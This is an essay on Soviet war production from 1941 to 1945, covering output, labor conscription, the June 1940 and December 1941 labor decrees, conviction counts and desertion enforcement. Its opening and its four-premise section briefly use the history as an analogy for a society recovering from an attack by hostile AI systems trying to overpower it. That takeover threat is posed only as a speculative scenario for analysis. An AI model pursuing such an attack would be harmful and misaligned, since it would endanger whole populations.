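# Forced labor, hunger and coercion in Soviet war production, 1941–45

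## The Soviet war economy in 1941–42 and the argument drawn from it

The Soviet war economy was the factories, farms, railways and labor that supplied the Soviet armed forces from the German invasion of 22 June 1941 to the German surrender in May 1945. By 1942 it had lost a third of its output but still produced more weapons than Germany. The government drafted civilians into jobs, prosecuted workers who left or came late, put prisoners and deported peoples to work, and fed much of the population too little. Historians disagree about how much weapons production depended on those measures. The answer also bears on whether a present-day society could recover in the same way if one or more hostile AI systems attacked it and tried to overpower it.

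The German armies had advanced more than a thousand kilometers by the end of September 1941, taking Kiev and all but cutting off Leningrad, as Barber and Harrison recount in *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945* (2006). By December they had overrun only 7 percent of Soviet territory, but 39 percent of the prewar population had lived there. At the furthest German advance, in November 1942, the share was 42 percent. Michael Haynes gives these figures in a review of two books on the home front by the historians Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer. The population figures include people who had since fled east or joined the army.

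Soviet officials also moved factories east, shipping more than 1,500 enterprises away from the front by rail before the end of 1941. Nearly half of all the plants they moved during the war went to the Urals. Harrison (2008) estimates in *Industry and the Economy* that the operation may have involved up to an eighth of the country's industrial assets. A tractor factory from Kharkov was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, but some other plants were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. The towns that received the factories were not ready. Kamensk-Uralsky, in the Urals, grew from 50,000 to 100,000 people in a few weeks, with no housing for the newcomers, a poor water supply and no sewers.

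### Output, workers and consumption

Most of what economists know about the size of the Soviet war economy comes from Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, who rebuilt its national accounts from published and archival records. In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison (2005) puts Soviet gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced, at $417 billion in 1940, $359 billion in 1941 and $274 billion in 1942, all in 1990 prices. German GDP in 1942 was $417 billion, the same as the Soviet figure for 1940.

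With two-thirds of Germany's output, the Soviet Union fielded about 50 percent more soldiers than Germany on the eastern front. Soviet industry made 3.3 rifles in 1942 for every one that German industry made available for that front. The ratio was 3.5 for guns and 2.4 for combat aircraft. These ratios involve some guesswork, because Germany was also fighting elsewhere and Harrison assumes that 90 percent of its forces and weapons went east.

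The workforce shrank slightly more than output did. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, counts 86.8 million working people, including soldiers, in 1940 and 54.7 million in 1942. He does not claim the figures are accurate to the nearest hundred thousand, but errors of that size would not change the pattern.

| | 1940, millions | 1942, millions | Share in 1940 | Share in 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
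| Farming | 49.3 | 24.3 | 57% | 44% |
| Civilian industry | 12.0 | 5.9 | 14% | 11% |
| Defense industry | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2% | 5% |
| Construction, transport, trade, services | 18.8 | 10.4 | 22% | 19% |
| Armed forces | 5.0 | 11.3 | 6% | 21% |
| All | 86.8 | 54.7 | | |

Farming and civilian industry each lost about half their workers, mostly for reasons other than transfers to arms factories. The working population fell by 32 million, chiefly because Germany had occupied Soviet territory, while the army and the defense industry together gained about 7 million people. Changes in each sector's share of the working population are a better guide to how the government reallocated people, and by that measure the largest shift was into the army. Specialized arms plants added only 900,000 people, but their output more than tripled because each worker produced more than twice as much as before.

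The 2.7 million people in those plants were a small part of the labor that the war absorbed. Shells are made from steel, steelmaking requires coal, and coal miners need bread. Harrison traced these chains with an input-output table, which records what each branch of the economy buys from every other. He calculated that the armed forces and everyone who worked directly or indirectly for them made up 16 percent of the working population in 1940 and 52 percent in 1942.

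Output also shifted to defense, which took 17 percent of national product in 1940 and 61 percent of a much smaller total in 1942. The size of the fall in civilian consumption is less certain. Harrison estimates in one paper that total consumption halved between 1940 and 1942, and in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime* (2008), drafted within weeks of the other, that it fell by about 60 percent. Part of the drop reflects the smaller population on Soviet-held land. Both papers put consumption per head in 1943 about 40 percent below the prewar level, which rearmament had already reduced.

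### Coercion, hardship, sacrifice and incentive

Accounts of how people lived and worked in this economy often run together four things.

- **Coercion** is getting people to work by threatening them with punishment or loss.
- **Hardship** is what shortage does to people without anyone threatening them. A town with twice its old population and no sewers is hard on volunteers and conscripts alike.
- **Willing sacrifice** is giving up comfort, health or safety because one wants the war won. The person would do it with no penalty in view.
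- **An ordinary incentive** is a gain on offer, such as a wage or a promotion. Someone who turns it down is no worse off than before.

All four could occur in one working day, as in the case of an imagined young village woman whom the authorities have sent to a relocated arms plant in the Urals in 1942. The details of her day are real, but they come from several plants and towns, and one or two are from other years of the war.

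Many workers in the plants that had moved east slept in dugouts or on the floor beside their machines. The state coerced workers with the threat of criminal punishment. A decree of 26 June 1940 made it a crime to start work more than 20 minutes late, and a decree of 26 December 1941 provided for five to eight years' imprisonment for those who quit and went home.

One factory in Chapaevsk had 40 spoons and 40 bowls for 1,400 workers, and residents of Kamensk-Uralsky could visit the bathhouse only once every 37 days. These conditions resulted from shortages and were not intended as punishment.

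In Chelyabinsk, workers had to install a heavy press for making tank turrets, a job that would have taken four to six months in peacetime. The managers brought in food and camp beds so that work could continue without a break, and the press was running within a fortnight. Vasilii Emelyanov, a defense-industry manager whose memoir Harrison quotes, recalled that the men worked "silently, without words" and as if they were a single organism. Some of this was surely willing sacrifice, but the account is a manager's recollection in a Soviet collection about the heroism of the rear, and the workers might have described the fortnight differently.

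She earns a wage for all this, an ordinary but weak incentive. In 1943, food prices in the markets where peasants sold their own produce reached ten times the prewar level, and in 1945 the real wage in state employment was still only about half its 1940 level.

Her ration is harder to classify. A bigger ration for a more important job is an incentive, but plants also cut the food of workers who missed their output quotas. Haynes describes the vicious circle that could follow, in which people weakened as their rations shrank. Taking away part of a person's bread is a threat when she has little else to eat, so the same ration system could reward some workers and coerce others.

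The distinctions matter because the misery of the Soviet home front does not show how much coercion drove it. Hardship did not by itself increase production and often hindered it, as hungry people stole from their workplaces and workers from the countryside ran back there in huge numbers. One young worker in a cotton factory soaked her clothes in cotton oil so that her family, especially her little brother, could suck it out of the cloth at home. Much of the coercion fell on people fleeing hardship, and a better-fed workforce might have needed less coercion.

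A threat also does not prove that the person under it was unwilling. One worker's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome of a war, so even someone who badly wants victory has a reason to leave the work to others. Barber and Harrison apply this reasoning to the army's savage discipline. They argue that its burden was unjust but that it served each soldier's interest because it kept all the others in place. The same could be true of factories. Some workers bound by a law against leaving may have wanted everyone, themselves included, to stay, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they built tanks from fear of punishment or a desire for victory.

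### The argument in four premises

One can draw a pessimistic argument about present-day societies from the Soviet case. The argument has no known published source in this form, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. The Soviet recovery required an extreme diversion of labor and consumption to the war.
2. Coercion was what achieved that diversion.
3. Present-day societies could not, or would not, do the same.
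4. Defense against a hostile AI would require the same.

If all four hold, a present-day society that a hostile AI had badly damaged would fail where the Soviet Union succeeded.

The premise about diversion is the safest of the four, and Harrison offers a way to define "extreme". A country at war has to spend a minimum amount to replace the soldiers and weapons it loses. It also has to leave a minimum for civilians, or the population and the capital stock (buildings and machinery) will shrink. Harrison conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 was too small to cover both. The army grew that year, while the population and the capital stock shrank.

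The share of output devoted to the war was less unusual in itself. Barber and Harrison point out that Germany was also putting more than three-fifths of its output into the war by 1942, although the Soviet Union reached that level much faster. The Soviet diversion was so brutal because the country was poor to begin with. A rich society has a larger surplus above subsistence, so it could give up the same share of output and leave its people far better fed. Anyone who applies the premise to the present has to say whether it requires the same share of output or the same suffering.

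The argument requires that Soviet weapons production depended on coercion, not just that the state coerced its workers on a vast scale, which nobody seriously disputes. Harrison names coercion as one of three things that sped up the mobilization, along with prewar preparation and national feeling. Haynes puts far more weight on coercion and objects when Goldman and Filtzer write of a "failure of repression", since no other country, he argues, had labor laws as draconian for its own people. He may well be right about the scale of coercion, but that leaves its effect open, because a law can convict millions of people and still keep rather few of them at their machines.

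The premise is also unclear about which coercion is meant. Between 1930 and the war the state had forced the peasants into collective farms, which caused millions of deaths and gave the state first claim on the harvest. According to Harrison, its share of the grain crop rose from 38 percent in 1940 to 47 percent in 1942, even as the crop collapsed. So someone could think that the wartime penalties achieved little and still hold that the recovery depended on coercion, most of it from a decade earlier.

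The premise about present-day societies combines two claims, "could not" and "would not", that need different evidence. "Could not" means that the government lacks the capacity, for example because it has no way of finding and assigning workers or no control over the food supply. Such powers take years to build, so a society that lacked them when it was attacked would probably continue to lack them. "Would not" means that the government has the means but voters, legislators or the workers themselves refuse. People can change their minds quickly under attack, so peacetime opinion is a poor guide to what they would refuse. Harrison notes that the leading democracies also sacrificed lives for victory in the Second World War, though their leaders had to answer for it. Britain's Parliament replaced the prime minister in 1940, when the war was going badly, and the voters replaced his successor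 in 1945.

Willingness did not come at once in the Soviet Union either. Some people at first expected German rule to be milder than Stalin's, and many more waited to see who would win. Harrison thinks national feeling took many months to build, perhaps even one or two years, as the nature of the occupation became clear. Until then, orders from Stalin and his subordinates, backed by the political police, took its place. I take the pessimistic view that coercion matters most during such a delay, since a society that relies on consent may not get it in time.

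The premise about AI is the least tested, because no such attack has happened. The Soviet Union needed tens of millions of workers because it grew its food largely by hand and fought with mass-produced steel weapons. It also had an interior that the enemy never reached, months to rebuild there, and allies whose aid added about 5 percent to its resources in 1942. A hostile AI might leave its victims less time, or might pose a threat that extra miners and lathe operators could not counter. Even the historical side of the comparison rests on one country. Harrison observes that every other relatively poor country that came under serious attack in the two world wars was defeated.

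## Labor conscription and who could be sent to work

On 30 June 1941, eight days after the invasion, the Soviet government set up a committee to distribute labor through mobilization, the compulsory assignment of civilians to a specified job and place. Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer (2023), in *Крепость темная и суровая*, the Russian edition of their history of the home front, write that no country had ever had such control over labor, in peace or in war. That fairly describes the state's formal powers, but the committee took a long time to become effective, and by 1943 it could not find the workers that industry wanted.

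### From a plant's request to a bed in a barracks

The committee's members came from the government, the state planning commission, the NKVD (the interior ministry and security police) and the Labor Reserves, a national network of trade schools (Viktor Zemskov, *Workforce organization and tightening of labor legislation during the Great Patriotic War*, 2014).

Plants that were short of workers submitted requests, as did the people's commissariats, or ministries, that ran their industries. The committee compared these requests with its count of able-bodied people who had no job, then planned how many people to mobilize and where. The local soviets, the councils that governed towns and districts, had to find their share of the recruits. Recruits had no say in where they went. Many of the jobs were far away, so the committee had a section for transport.

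The receiving plant had to house, feed and clothe the newly arrived workers. According to Goldman and Filtzer, they lived in hastily built barracks with no kitchen, toilets, heating or running water, and ate in a canteen.

Conscription of civilians for labor started slowly. In the second half of 1941 the authorities sent only about 121,000 civilians to war plants, heavy industry, priority building sites and transport. In the same months they sent more than 700,000 reservists, whom the army considered unfit for combat, to similar work in construction battalions and labor columns. The army already had registers and recruiting offices, while the committee had to build its own.

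Volunteers also outnumbered the committee's early recruits. Zemskov counts about 500,000 housewives who went into production, and 360,000 pupils from the top three school grades, in the second half of 1941 alone. The figures come from Soviet publications, which had strong reasons to call people volunteers, but even half as many would have been several times the number the committee first recruited.

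The Soviet case only partly supports the idea that a society must have such powers before an attack in order to use them. The government created the committee in eight days, but for the first half-year it relied mostly on an older system of military conscription and on people who came on their own. In February 1942 the committee had bureaus in 156 cities. By mid-1944 it had 279 in cities and urban districts and another 148 in provinces and republics. Until the autumn of 1942 other agencies did part of the same job, which, Zemskov notes, made it harder to count workers and use them sensibly.

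### The decrees of June 1941 and February 1942

The quickest way to get more labor was to have people already at work work longer hours. A decree of 26 June 1941 made overtime compulsory and extended the adult working day from the normal eight hours to as many as 11, six days a week, with no holidays. Zemskov reports that in the first months the decree let industry use about a third more of its capacity, which is roughly what adding three hours to an eight-hour day would give.

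The decree of 13 February 1942 applied to able-bodied townspeople who did not yet work for the state, men aged 16 to 55 and women aged 16 to 45. For the duration of the war, they had to work in production or construction, with priority for aircraft, tanks, weapons, ammunition, metals, chemicals and fuel. The decree exempted students in secondary and higher education, and those aged 16 to 18 who were due to be drafted into trade schools instead. It also exempted mothers of children under eight if nobody else in the family could look after the children, so a mother could be called up if a grandmother at home could do so. Courts could try anyone who evaded the call-up.

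This decree required people to work where they lived, but labor mobilization in general did not have that limit. The committee moved many recruits between provinces, and these recruits made up a large share of the new workers in the Urals, the Kuzbass coalfield in Siberia, and the Moscow region.

Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing Goldman and Filtzer's book in Australian Book Review, points out that the state had already drafted villagers for labor from time to time in the 1930s. Extending the draft to the towns was new. The government publicized the measure, appealing to patriotism in the same week that it threatened prosecution. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed the decree and followed it with an editorial. Two days later Zaria Vostoka (1942), the party's paper in Tbilisi, reprinted the editorial under the headline "In the interests of defending the fatherland and routing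 the enemy".

### Women, teenagers, peasants and Central Asians

The February decree must have affected mainly women, since most able-bodied men in the towns were in the army or already had jobs. Women's share of the industrial workforce rose from 41 percent in 1940 to 53 percent in 1944, and their share in transport and communications rose from 24 to 45 percent. They also moved into skilled trades that had been almost entirely male. Between early 1941 and the end of 1942, their share of metal lathe operators doubled to 33 percent, and their share of drivers rose from 3.5 to 19 percent. These shares rose partly because men left, and Zemskov does not say how many of the women were drafted. By 1945, 70 percent of Russian women were in waged work, according to *The Labor System in Crisis*, a chapter of Goldman and Filtzer's book.

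The main route into work for teenagers was the Labor Reserve schools, which trained workers for factories, skilled trades and the railways. The committee drafted 2.1 million young people into them from 1942 to July 1945, and about 2.5 million passed through the system during the war. About 42 percent of those who finished had trained for metalworking, the largest group, and 26 percent for building and related trades. Pupils produced goods for the war while still in training, and leaving a school without permission was a crime.

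Many other young people went straight to the factory floor. By the end of 1942, 15 percent of workers and office staff were under 18, compared with 6 percent in 1939. A young woman at a plant in Molotov (now Perm) described the 14- and 15-year-olds there in a letter to the front. She wrote that one boy stood on two boxes to reach the spindle of his machine and threw his whole body against the lever to change its speed. She was writing to encourage soldiers and made him a hero, but the boxes are probably real. Raisa Smelaya, a 14-year-old evacuee whom Goldman and Filtzer quote, was in the eighth grade when she worked in the foundry of a war plant in Kazakhstan. Her shifts ran from seven to seven, sometimes by day and sometimes by night, and were longer than the legal maximum for adults.

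The draft increasingly took peasants as the supply of townspeople without jobs ran low. In 1942, villagers made up 23 percent of the people the committee mobilized for permanent work in industry, construction and transport. Their share rose to 59 percent in 1943 and 62 percent in 1944. Zemskov writes that by 1943 there were almost no jobless townspeople left to draw on, especially in the east.

Farms that had lost their workers still had to bring in the harvest, so a decree of 13 April 1942 let the state mobilize people from towns and villages for farm work. The countryside was giving up permanent workers and getting seasonal ones in return. This was a poor exchange for farming but probably suited arms production, because plants needed their lathe operators all year, while farms needed most of their extra workers for only a few weeks.

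Conscripts from Central Asia travelled the farthest. *The Labor System in Crisis* estimates that hundreds of thousands of Central Asian peasants were sent to the eastern industrial towns. A closer figure is hard to give because Zemskov's totals do not count them separately. Fitzpatrick singles out the accounts of villagers who arrived at factories in the Urals wearing sandals and speaking no Russian, to work in freezing conditions. By then some factories, mines and timber operations had workers from more than fifty national and ethnic groups. Even willing recruits were of limited use at first if they could not understand the foreman, and those without winter shoes might not last long enough to learn. The leaders of the Central Asian republics eventually demanded that Moscow return their citizens.

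The state also conscripted Soviet Germans into militarized work units, under a separate and harsher regime.

### Counting the conscripts

Goldman and Filtzer's total for wartime labor mobilization is about 15 million people. Zemskov's figures for the committee offer a way to test it.

| Thousands | Permanent work | Trade schools | Seasonal work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 734 | 826 | 1,396 | 2,956 |
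| 1943 | 891 | 771 | 2,039 | 3,700 |
| 1944 | 1,113 | 500 | 2,227 | 3,840 |
| January–July 1945 | 273 | 25 | 1,089 | 1,387 |
| All | 3,010 | 2,121 | 6,751 | 11,883 |

(Zemskov prints 3,956 for the total in 1942. This looks like a misprint, since the columns for that year, and the grand total, add up only with 2,956.)

The Defense Commissariat mobilized another 1.58 million reservists for mines, power stations, metalworks and other civilian sites, which brings the total to about 13.5 million. The 121,000 people whom the authorities placed in late 1941 raise it to 13.6 million. If the 1.58 million does not already include the 700,000 reservists in the construction battalions and labor columns of 1941, the total is 14.3 million. Trade-school recruits from 1941 would add perhaps 350,000. A figure of about 15 million is believable, but only on a generous count.

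The headline total is also easy to misread, because more than half of the committee's recruits did seasonal work, and someone who went to the harvest three summers in a row probably appears in the figures three times. The committee and the Defense Commissariat together made 4.6 million permanent assignments over the whole war, or 6.7 million with the trade schools. That is less than half the headline total, but still a very large number in a country where only 18.4 million people were in waged or salaried work at the start of 1943.

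### The labor shortage of 1943

The gap between the committee's plans and its results widened as the war went on. By one estimate, the economy in 1943 received little more than half of the people mobilized for it, and the defense industries got about 30 percent fewer than the plan had allocated to them. The first figure is measured against the number of people called up and the second against the number promised. Both are best treated as rough, but the shortfall itself is not in doubt. Oleg Khlevniuk (2022), in *The Soviet home front during the Great Patriotic War*, a survey of recent research, reports that plans for moving workers between industries and regions fell well short. *The Labor System in Crisis* describes backlogs so large that they undermined any semblance of planning.

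A shortfall on this scale could also affect the table, because Zemskov does not say whether he counts people at call-up or on arrival. If he counts them at call-up, the 891,000 permanent recruits of 1943 might have added only about half a million workers.

Demand for labor was rising as the supply of workers ran out. When the Red Army retook the occupied regions, industry had only 17 percent of its prewar workforce in the occupied parts of Russia and in Ukraine, and 6 percent in Belorussia. Rebuilding these regions required people, and from the autumn of 1943 some of the workers who had gone east with their plants began to return.

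Local officials had to fill the labor draft quotas, but a district that gave up its last strong adults still had to deliver grain to the state. Villages and their authorities resisted the draft, and *The Labor System in Crisis* describes fierce fights over labor among local soviets, collective farms and industry.

Many individuals also evaded the call-up, and the state did not pursue them very hard. When it declared an amnesty in 1945, 17,062 people were serving sentences of compulsory work for evading the February 1942 draft, and 6,140 for evading or leaving farm mobilization. More than 450,000 were serving such sentences for absence or lateness at work. These figures cover only people under sentence at the time, so they omit earlier convictions. Even so, workers who were late seem to have run a greater risk of punishment than people who never reported for the call-up, perhaps because plants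 kept registers of their workers and towns had no such record of people who stayed at home.

Quotas also encouraged officials to send whoever they could find. Khlevniuk notes that the draft often took people who could not do the work they were drafted to do. According to *The Labor System in Crisis*, hundreds of thousands of newly mobilized workers fled home, while others fell ill and died, some from starvation.

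### Whether evasion made the system work better

Goldman and Filtzer see the outcome as an impasse. In a passage Khlevniuk quotes, they write that the mobilization system had run out of people to mobilize and was becoming more and more chaotic. Khlevniuk accepts their facts and adds that the system was also becoming more realistic and effective.

Khlevniuk reasons that because Moscow was asking for more workers than the country had, nobody could carry out the whole plan, and people lower down had to decide which parts to drop. Plants, ministries and regions made informal agreements about who would get which workers. Khlevniuk sees the same pattern elsewhere in the war economy. In 1941 trains were carrying large amounts of evacuated freight that had lost its papers and had no destination. In September the government let regional authorities and ministries use it as they saw fit, which made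 it more useful than if it had waited for a central decision.

In *Listening to the Soviet Union's "Silent" Majority*, Khlevniuk (2023) extends the argument to ordinary people. He argues that most of those who evaded labor duties were trying to get by, not opposing the regime. He thinks their lawbreaking did more to strengthen the system, "to a certain degree", than to weaken it. To take a hypothetical case, a woman who dodges a posting to a distant mine may do more for the war by staying to bring in the harvest. Similarly, a man who runs away from one plant may take a job at another, which keeps his labor in the war economy. Khlevniuk reports that managers were eager to hire runaways despite the risk.

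The argument is weaker for people who had already made the journey. When a Central Asian conscript reached the Urals, worked badly for two months and then fled home, the state had used train space, food and a bed for very little work. His farm also lost him for the season, or permanently if he died in the Urals. Informal agreements also failed to prevent plainly wasteful transfers. Khlevniuk himself mentions regions that were sending workers to each other at the same time.

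Zemskov writes that local residents were less inclined to leave their jobs without permission than workers the state had brought in from other regions. This suggests that the draft worked tolerably well when it put people into jobs near their homes, as the February 1942 decree had intended, and much worse when it sent them thousands of kilometers away. Local officials who refused to give people up may have prevented some of the worst transfers.

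"Failure" is too strong for the draft as a whole. The committee called up more people for permanent work in 1944 than in either of the two previous years, and waged and salaried employment grew by 8.9 million between the start of 1943 and 1945, although much of that growth must have come from regions the army had retaken. No one has measured what strict enforcement would have achieved, so Khlevniuk's claim remains a judgment. I find it persuasive if the alternative is trying to carry out every order from Moscow, which would have taken even more workers from the farms and filled the barracks with people the plants could not feed. A smaller draft that left the Central Asian peasants at home would probably have been better than either, and fewer of them would have died.

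## Criminal penalties for leaving or missing work

The labor draft brought workers to plants, and the Soviet government used two criminal laws to keep them there. The decree of 26 June 1940 (the June decree) applied to almost everyone in state employment and carried fairly light sentences. The decree of 26 December 1941 (the December decree) applied to war industry and carried sentences of years in a camp. Courts passed at least nine million sentences under the two decrees by the end of 1945, but many of the workers who ran away were never caught.

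### What the decrees punished

The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet of the USSR (1940) issued the June decree a year before the German invasion. The decree, available in English as *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost*, forbade workers and office staff to quit or change employers without the director's consent. The director had to consent in only a few cases, such as when a doctors' commission found someone unfit for the job and the plant had no other suitable work, or when a college had admitted the worker.

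Cases went to the people's courts, the lowest ordinary courts. Workers who quit without permission could get two to four months in prison. Missing work without good reason was punished with up to six months of "corrective labor", which meant staying in the same job while the state kept up to a quarter of the wage. From October 1942, workers serving this sentence also lost part of their bread ration. The decree abolished dismissal for absence, presumably because a worker who wanted to leave could otherwise have stayed at home until the plant fired her. Directors who failed to prosecute offenders or who hired runaways also committed a crime.

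The text does not mention lateness. The 20-minute limit came from a government decree of January 1939, which counted workers that late as absent, as Sokolov explains in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*. Work rules of January 1941, which the International Commission of Jurists (1955) summarized in a collection of documents, widened the definition. Workers counted as absent if they lost more than 20 minutes by coming late, leaving early or overstaying their lunch break. They also counted as absent if they had three shorter delays in a month or four in two months, or if they arrived drunk. The commission notes that the Supreme Court accepted a late train or tram as an excuse.

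The December decree was much harsher. Khatanzeiskaia (2024) describes its terms in *Soviet criminal legislation on labor crimes and special features of its enforcement*. It declared war industry workers mobilized for the duration of the war and bound them to their plants. It classed leaving as "desertion", punishable by five to eight years' imprisonment, and sent cases to military tribunals. The decree covered plants that made aircraft, tanks, weapons, ammunition, warships and military chemicals, along with their suppliers. Workers at these plants who only missed a shift still came under the June decree.

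Teenagers were also liable. A secret decree of May 1941 had lowered the age of criminal responsibility to 14 for all offenses, though some Siberian judges had not heard of it by December and were still letting younger workers off. In summer 1942 the authorities limited the penalty for apprentices under 16 who left war plants to one year in a labor colony.

### Extension to other branches

The government soon applied the December decree well beyond arms production.

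| Date | Workers newly covered |
|---|---|
| 11 June 1942 | Coal and oil |
| 24 August 1942 | Railways and the plants that served them |
| 2 October 1942 | Iron and steel |
| 7 October 1942 | River and sea shipping |
| 10 October 1942 | Textiles |
| 14 November 1942 | Hired staff of NKVD camps and colonies |
| 31 December 1942 | Copper mining and smelting |
| 17 October 1943 | Electrical equipment |
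| 3 February 1944 | Plants of the heavy industry ministry |
| 15 March 1944 | Wood-chemical, acetone and butanol plants |

(Okolotin (2024), who studied the tribunals' cases against textile workers, dates that extension to 11 October.)

Most of these dates fall in the second half of 1942, when the German army was making its furthest advance and the pool of unemployed townspeople was running out. The arms plants needed coal, steel and transport for everything they made. Textile workers made uniforms, but their work was less closely tied to arms production. After November 1942, a clerk who quit her job at a labor camp could be sent to a labor camp as a prisoner. The government was still extending the decree to more workplaces on 19 April 1945, less than three weeks before the German surrender. Lavrentii Beria, the former head of the NKVD, told Stalin in 1946 that the decree bound more than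 seven million people.

### Counting the convictions

Khatanzeiskaia takes her yearly figures from a June 1946 report by the deputy chief prosecutor. The report lists 8,307,848 convictions under the June decree and 767,015 under the December decree. The table gives the figures in thousands.

| Year | June decree, all | Absence or lateness | Quitting | December decree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,689 | 1,435 | 253 | – |
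| 1941 | 1,804 | 1,533 | 271 | – |
| 1942 | 1,572 | 1,275 | 297 | 121 |
| 1943 | 1,121 | 962 | 160 | 335 |
| 1944 | 1,056 | 889 | 167 | 243 |
| 1945 | 1,067 | 959 | 118 | 68 |
| All | 8,308 | 7,053 | 1,265 | 767 |

(For 1945 the two kinds of offense add up to 10,000 more than the printed total. The smaller gaps come from rounding.)

Some 85 percent of the convictions under the June decree were for absence or lateness, so the usual penalty was a loss of wages. About three million of the convictions date from before the invasion. The government had to push hard for them because, in the summer of 1940, managers covered for absent workers by granting them two or three days of unpaid leave, and judges let offenders off with a public reprimand. The leadership replaced the chief prosecutor and had judges hear these cases without the usual lay assessors. The share of people imprisoned for quitting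 who got more than the two-month minimum rose from 38 percent in August 1940 to 86.5 percent in November.

Convictions under the December decree peaked at 335,071 in 1943. Khatanzeiskaia attributes the peak to officials who wanted to show results and to the decree's extension to new branches of the economy. That extension also helps explain why convictions for quitting under the June decree fell by almost half that year, since miners and steelworkers who left their jobs now counted as deserters.

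The justice ministry's totals are higher. It counted 8,663,868 convictions under the June decree and 889,044 under the December decree, nearly half a million more than the prosecutors did. Khatanzeiskaia does not reconcile the two sets, but most of the gap comes from 1940, for which the ministry counted 2,091,438 convictions and the prosecutors 1,688,526. Konstantin Gorshenin, chief prosecutor at the end of the war, gave 1,955,790 for the same months in a note to Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues. The prosecutors' table of 1946 was therefore probably compiled from incomplete returns. Its figure for the December decree in 1945 also looks too low, because another count has 69,216 convictions for the second half of that year alone. The ministry's totals are probably more accurate, because the courts reported directly to it.

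### From the factory gate to the tribunal

Young workers often left their factories to go home without thinking of it as desertion, Papkov writes in *Strafjustiz an der Arbeitsfront in der UdSSR in den Jahren 1941–1945*, a study of wartime labor justice in Siberia. For example, an 18-year-old lathe operator at an ammunition plant in Novosibirsk might have gone home to his village in November 1942 to fetch warm clothes.

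The plant kept the worker's passport in its safe and gave him a special pass instead. A secret government order of 3 January 1942 required the director to report a worker to the military prosecutor within one day of establishing that he had gone. The file contained the director's order declaring the worker a deserter, his passport and a note of any earlier offenses. The prosecutor had to charge him at once and send the file to the nearest tribunal.

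Under an order of 28 October 1942, the police had five days to find a worker accused of desertion. If they failed, they sent the prosecutor a certificate saying so, and the tribunal tried the worker in absence. It would probably sentence him to five years or more, and the police would put him on a wanted list. A worker who left to fetch his coat and returned to the plant after a fortnight might already have been convicted of desertion.

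Few of the officials who handled these cases had time to ask why a worker had left. In January 1943 the chairman of the tribunal for the Siberian Military District complained that files were arriving in disorder, in bundles of 200 to 300 or more a day. Many of the accusations were wrong. Prosecutors had to drop 137 of the 734 cases they received from a car plant in the Gorky region. Ten of the supposed deserters were ill, 18 were in the army and eight were studying. Another 53 cases were dropped because of the workers' living conditions; they had been sleeping in the workshops and had no proper clothes or shoes.

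The tribunals softened the decree somewhat. Up to 45 percent of those convicted in Siberia got the five-year minimum, and in 1943–44 another 3 to 5 percent got suspended sentences, which the decree did not provide for.

Workers who were caught and convicted of labor offenses could be kept in war industry as prisoners. In November 1942 the authorities set up several camps in the district of Novosibirsk where Combine 179, a huge ammunition works, was under construction. Most of the 10,000 or more inmates were workers from the local plants who had been convicted of such offenses. They went on working in the same plants and on the same building sites.

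Others waited a long time in prison for a trial. Khatanzeiskaia writes that tens of thousands died there while awaiting sentence under the December decree, but she cites a count of only 454 deaths in eight months of 1943, which would suggest several thousand over the whole time the decree was in force. In August and September 1943 a team of military judges and prosecutors inspected the prisons and released 3,417 exhausted or sick prisoners.

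### Trials in absence

The tribunals received 150,028 cases in 1942 and convicted 120,307 people. Convictions rose from an average of 2,652 a month in the first half of the year to 29,508 in December. In March 1943 Matvei Shkiryatov, a senior official of the Communist Party's control commission, reported on what had become of these people. Khatanzeiskaia gives his raw counts, and the percentages below are calculated from them.

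| Tribunals | Tried | Tried in absence | Later found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urals Military District | 35,120 | 22,104 | 1,422 | 6.4% |
| Volga Military District | 17,854 | 12,004 | 646 | 5.4% |
| NKVD troops | 78,406 | 44,430 | 2,779 | 6.3% |
| All | 131,380 | 78,538 | 4,847 | 6.2% |

(The printed share for the Urals is 5.1 percent, which does not match the counts beside it.)

The authorities caught about 44 percent of the convicted deserters in the table. This includes 52,842 whom the tribunals tried in person and 4,847 whom the police found after they had been tried in their absence. The last column covers only people tried in their absence, so the roughly 94 percent who escaped punishment are a share of that group, not of all convicted deserters. In Siberia, Papkov reports that trials in absence rose to between 70 and 90 percent of the total and that the police found only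 4 or 5 percent of the people convicted in them. This means that the authorities there caught between 14 and 34 percent of all convicted deserters.

Many runaways' cases never reached a tribunal. In four months of 1942, 1,172 workers left Uralmash, a heavy engineering works in Sverdlovsk, and the tribunals convicted 448 of them, or 38 percent. If the authorities caught 44 percent of those convicted, someone who left Uralmash had about a one in six chance of serving a sentence. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sets of cases, but it reflects the risk better than the 6 percent figure does.

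Kragh (2011), in *Stalinist Labour Coercion during World War II*, names four limits on enforcement: convictions in absentia, the cost of searching, congestion in the courts and offices, and collusion.

Finding deserters took a great deal of police work. Between January and August 1943 the police in the Novosibirsk region checked 542,247 people, not counting checks of residents at home, and found 8,133 deserters, about one for every 67 people. They raided markets and railway stations, searched forests, hunters' huts and apiaries, and posted men on river banks because some runaways travelled by boat in summer. Over the same months the number of deserters on the region's wanted list rose to 31,601.

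The people's courts were also congested. Cases under the June decree made up about 60 percent of their caseload, and in Novosibirsk the authorities opened six special courts to hear only these cases. An inspection in October 1942 found that courts had missed the deadline in at least 23 percent of cases. Some clerks hid delays by recording the date a judge finished with a file as the date it had arrived. On appeal, higher courts overturned about 44 percent of sentences. Even prison sentences that stood were not always carried out. In the first half of 1942, courts in the Molotov region sent the police 2,364 sentences, of which the police carried out 364.

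### Managers who hid runaways

Managers colluded because they had to meet production plans and were always short of workers. They were very tempted to hire skilled workers who had run away from other jobs, and they saw no obvious benefit in reporting their own absent workers if the police were unlikely to return them.

In July 1944 investigators found that two Moscow plants, No. 24 and No. 28, had arranged to employ workers who had run away from an aircraft-industry plant in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. Plant 28 had taken on 24 of them and Plant 24 had taken 19, mostly fitters and turners. In Plant 24's tool shop, investigators found another 25 people from other factories. Rygin, an assistant director of Plant 28 and a captain of state security, had persuaded a local military commissar to register the newcomers as mobilized workers. In exchange he sent the commissar less skilled men from his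 plant.

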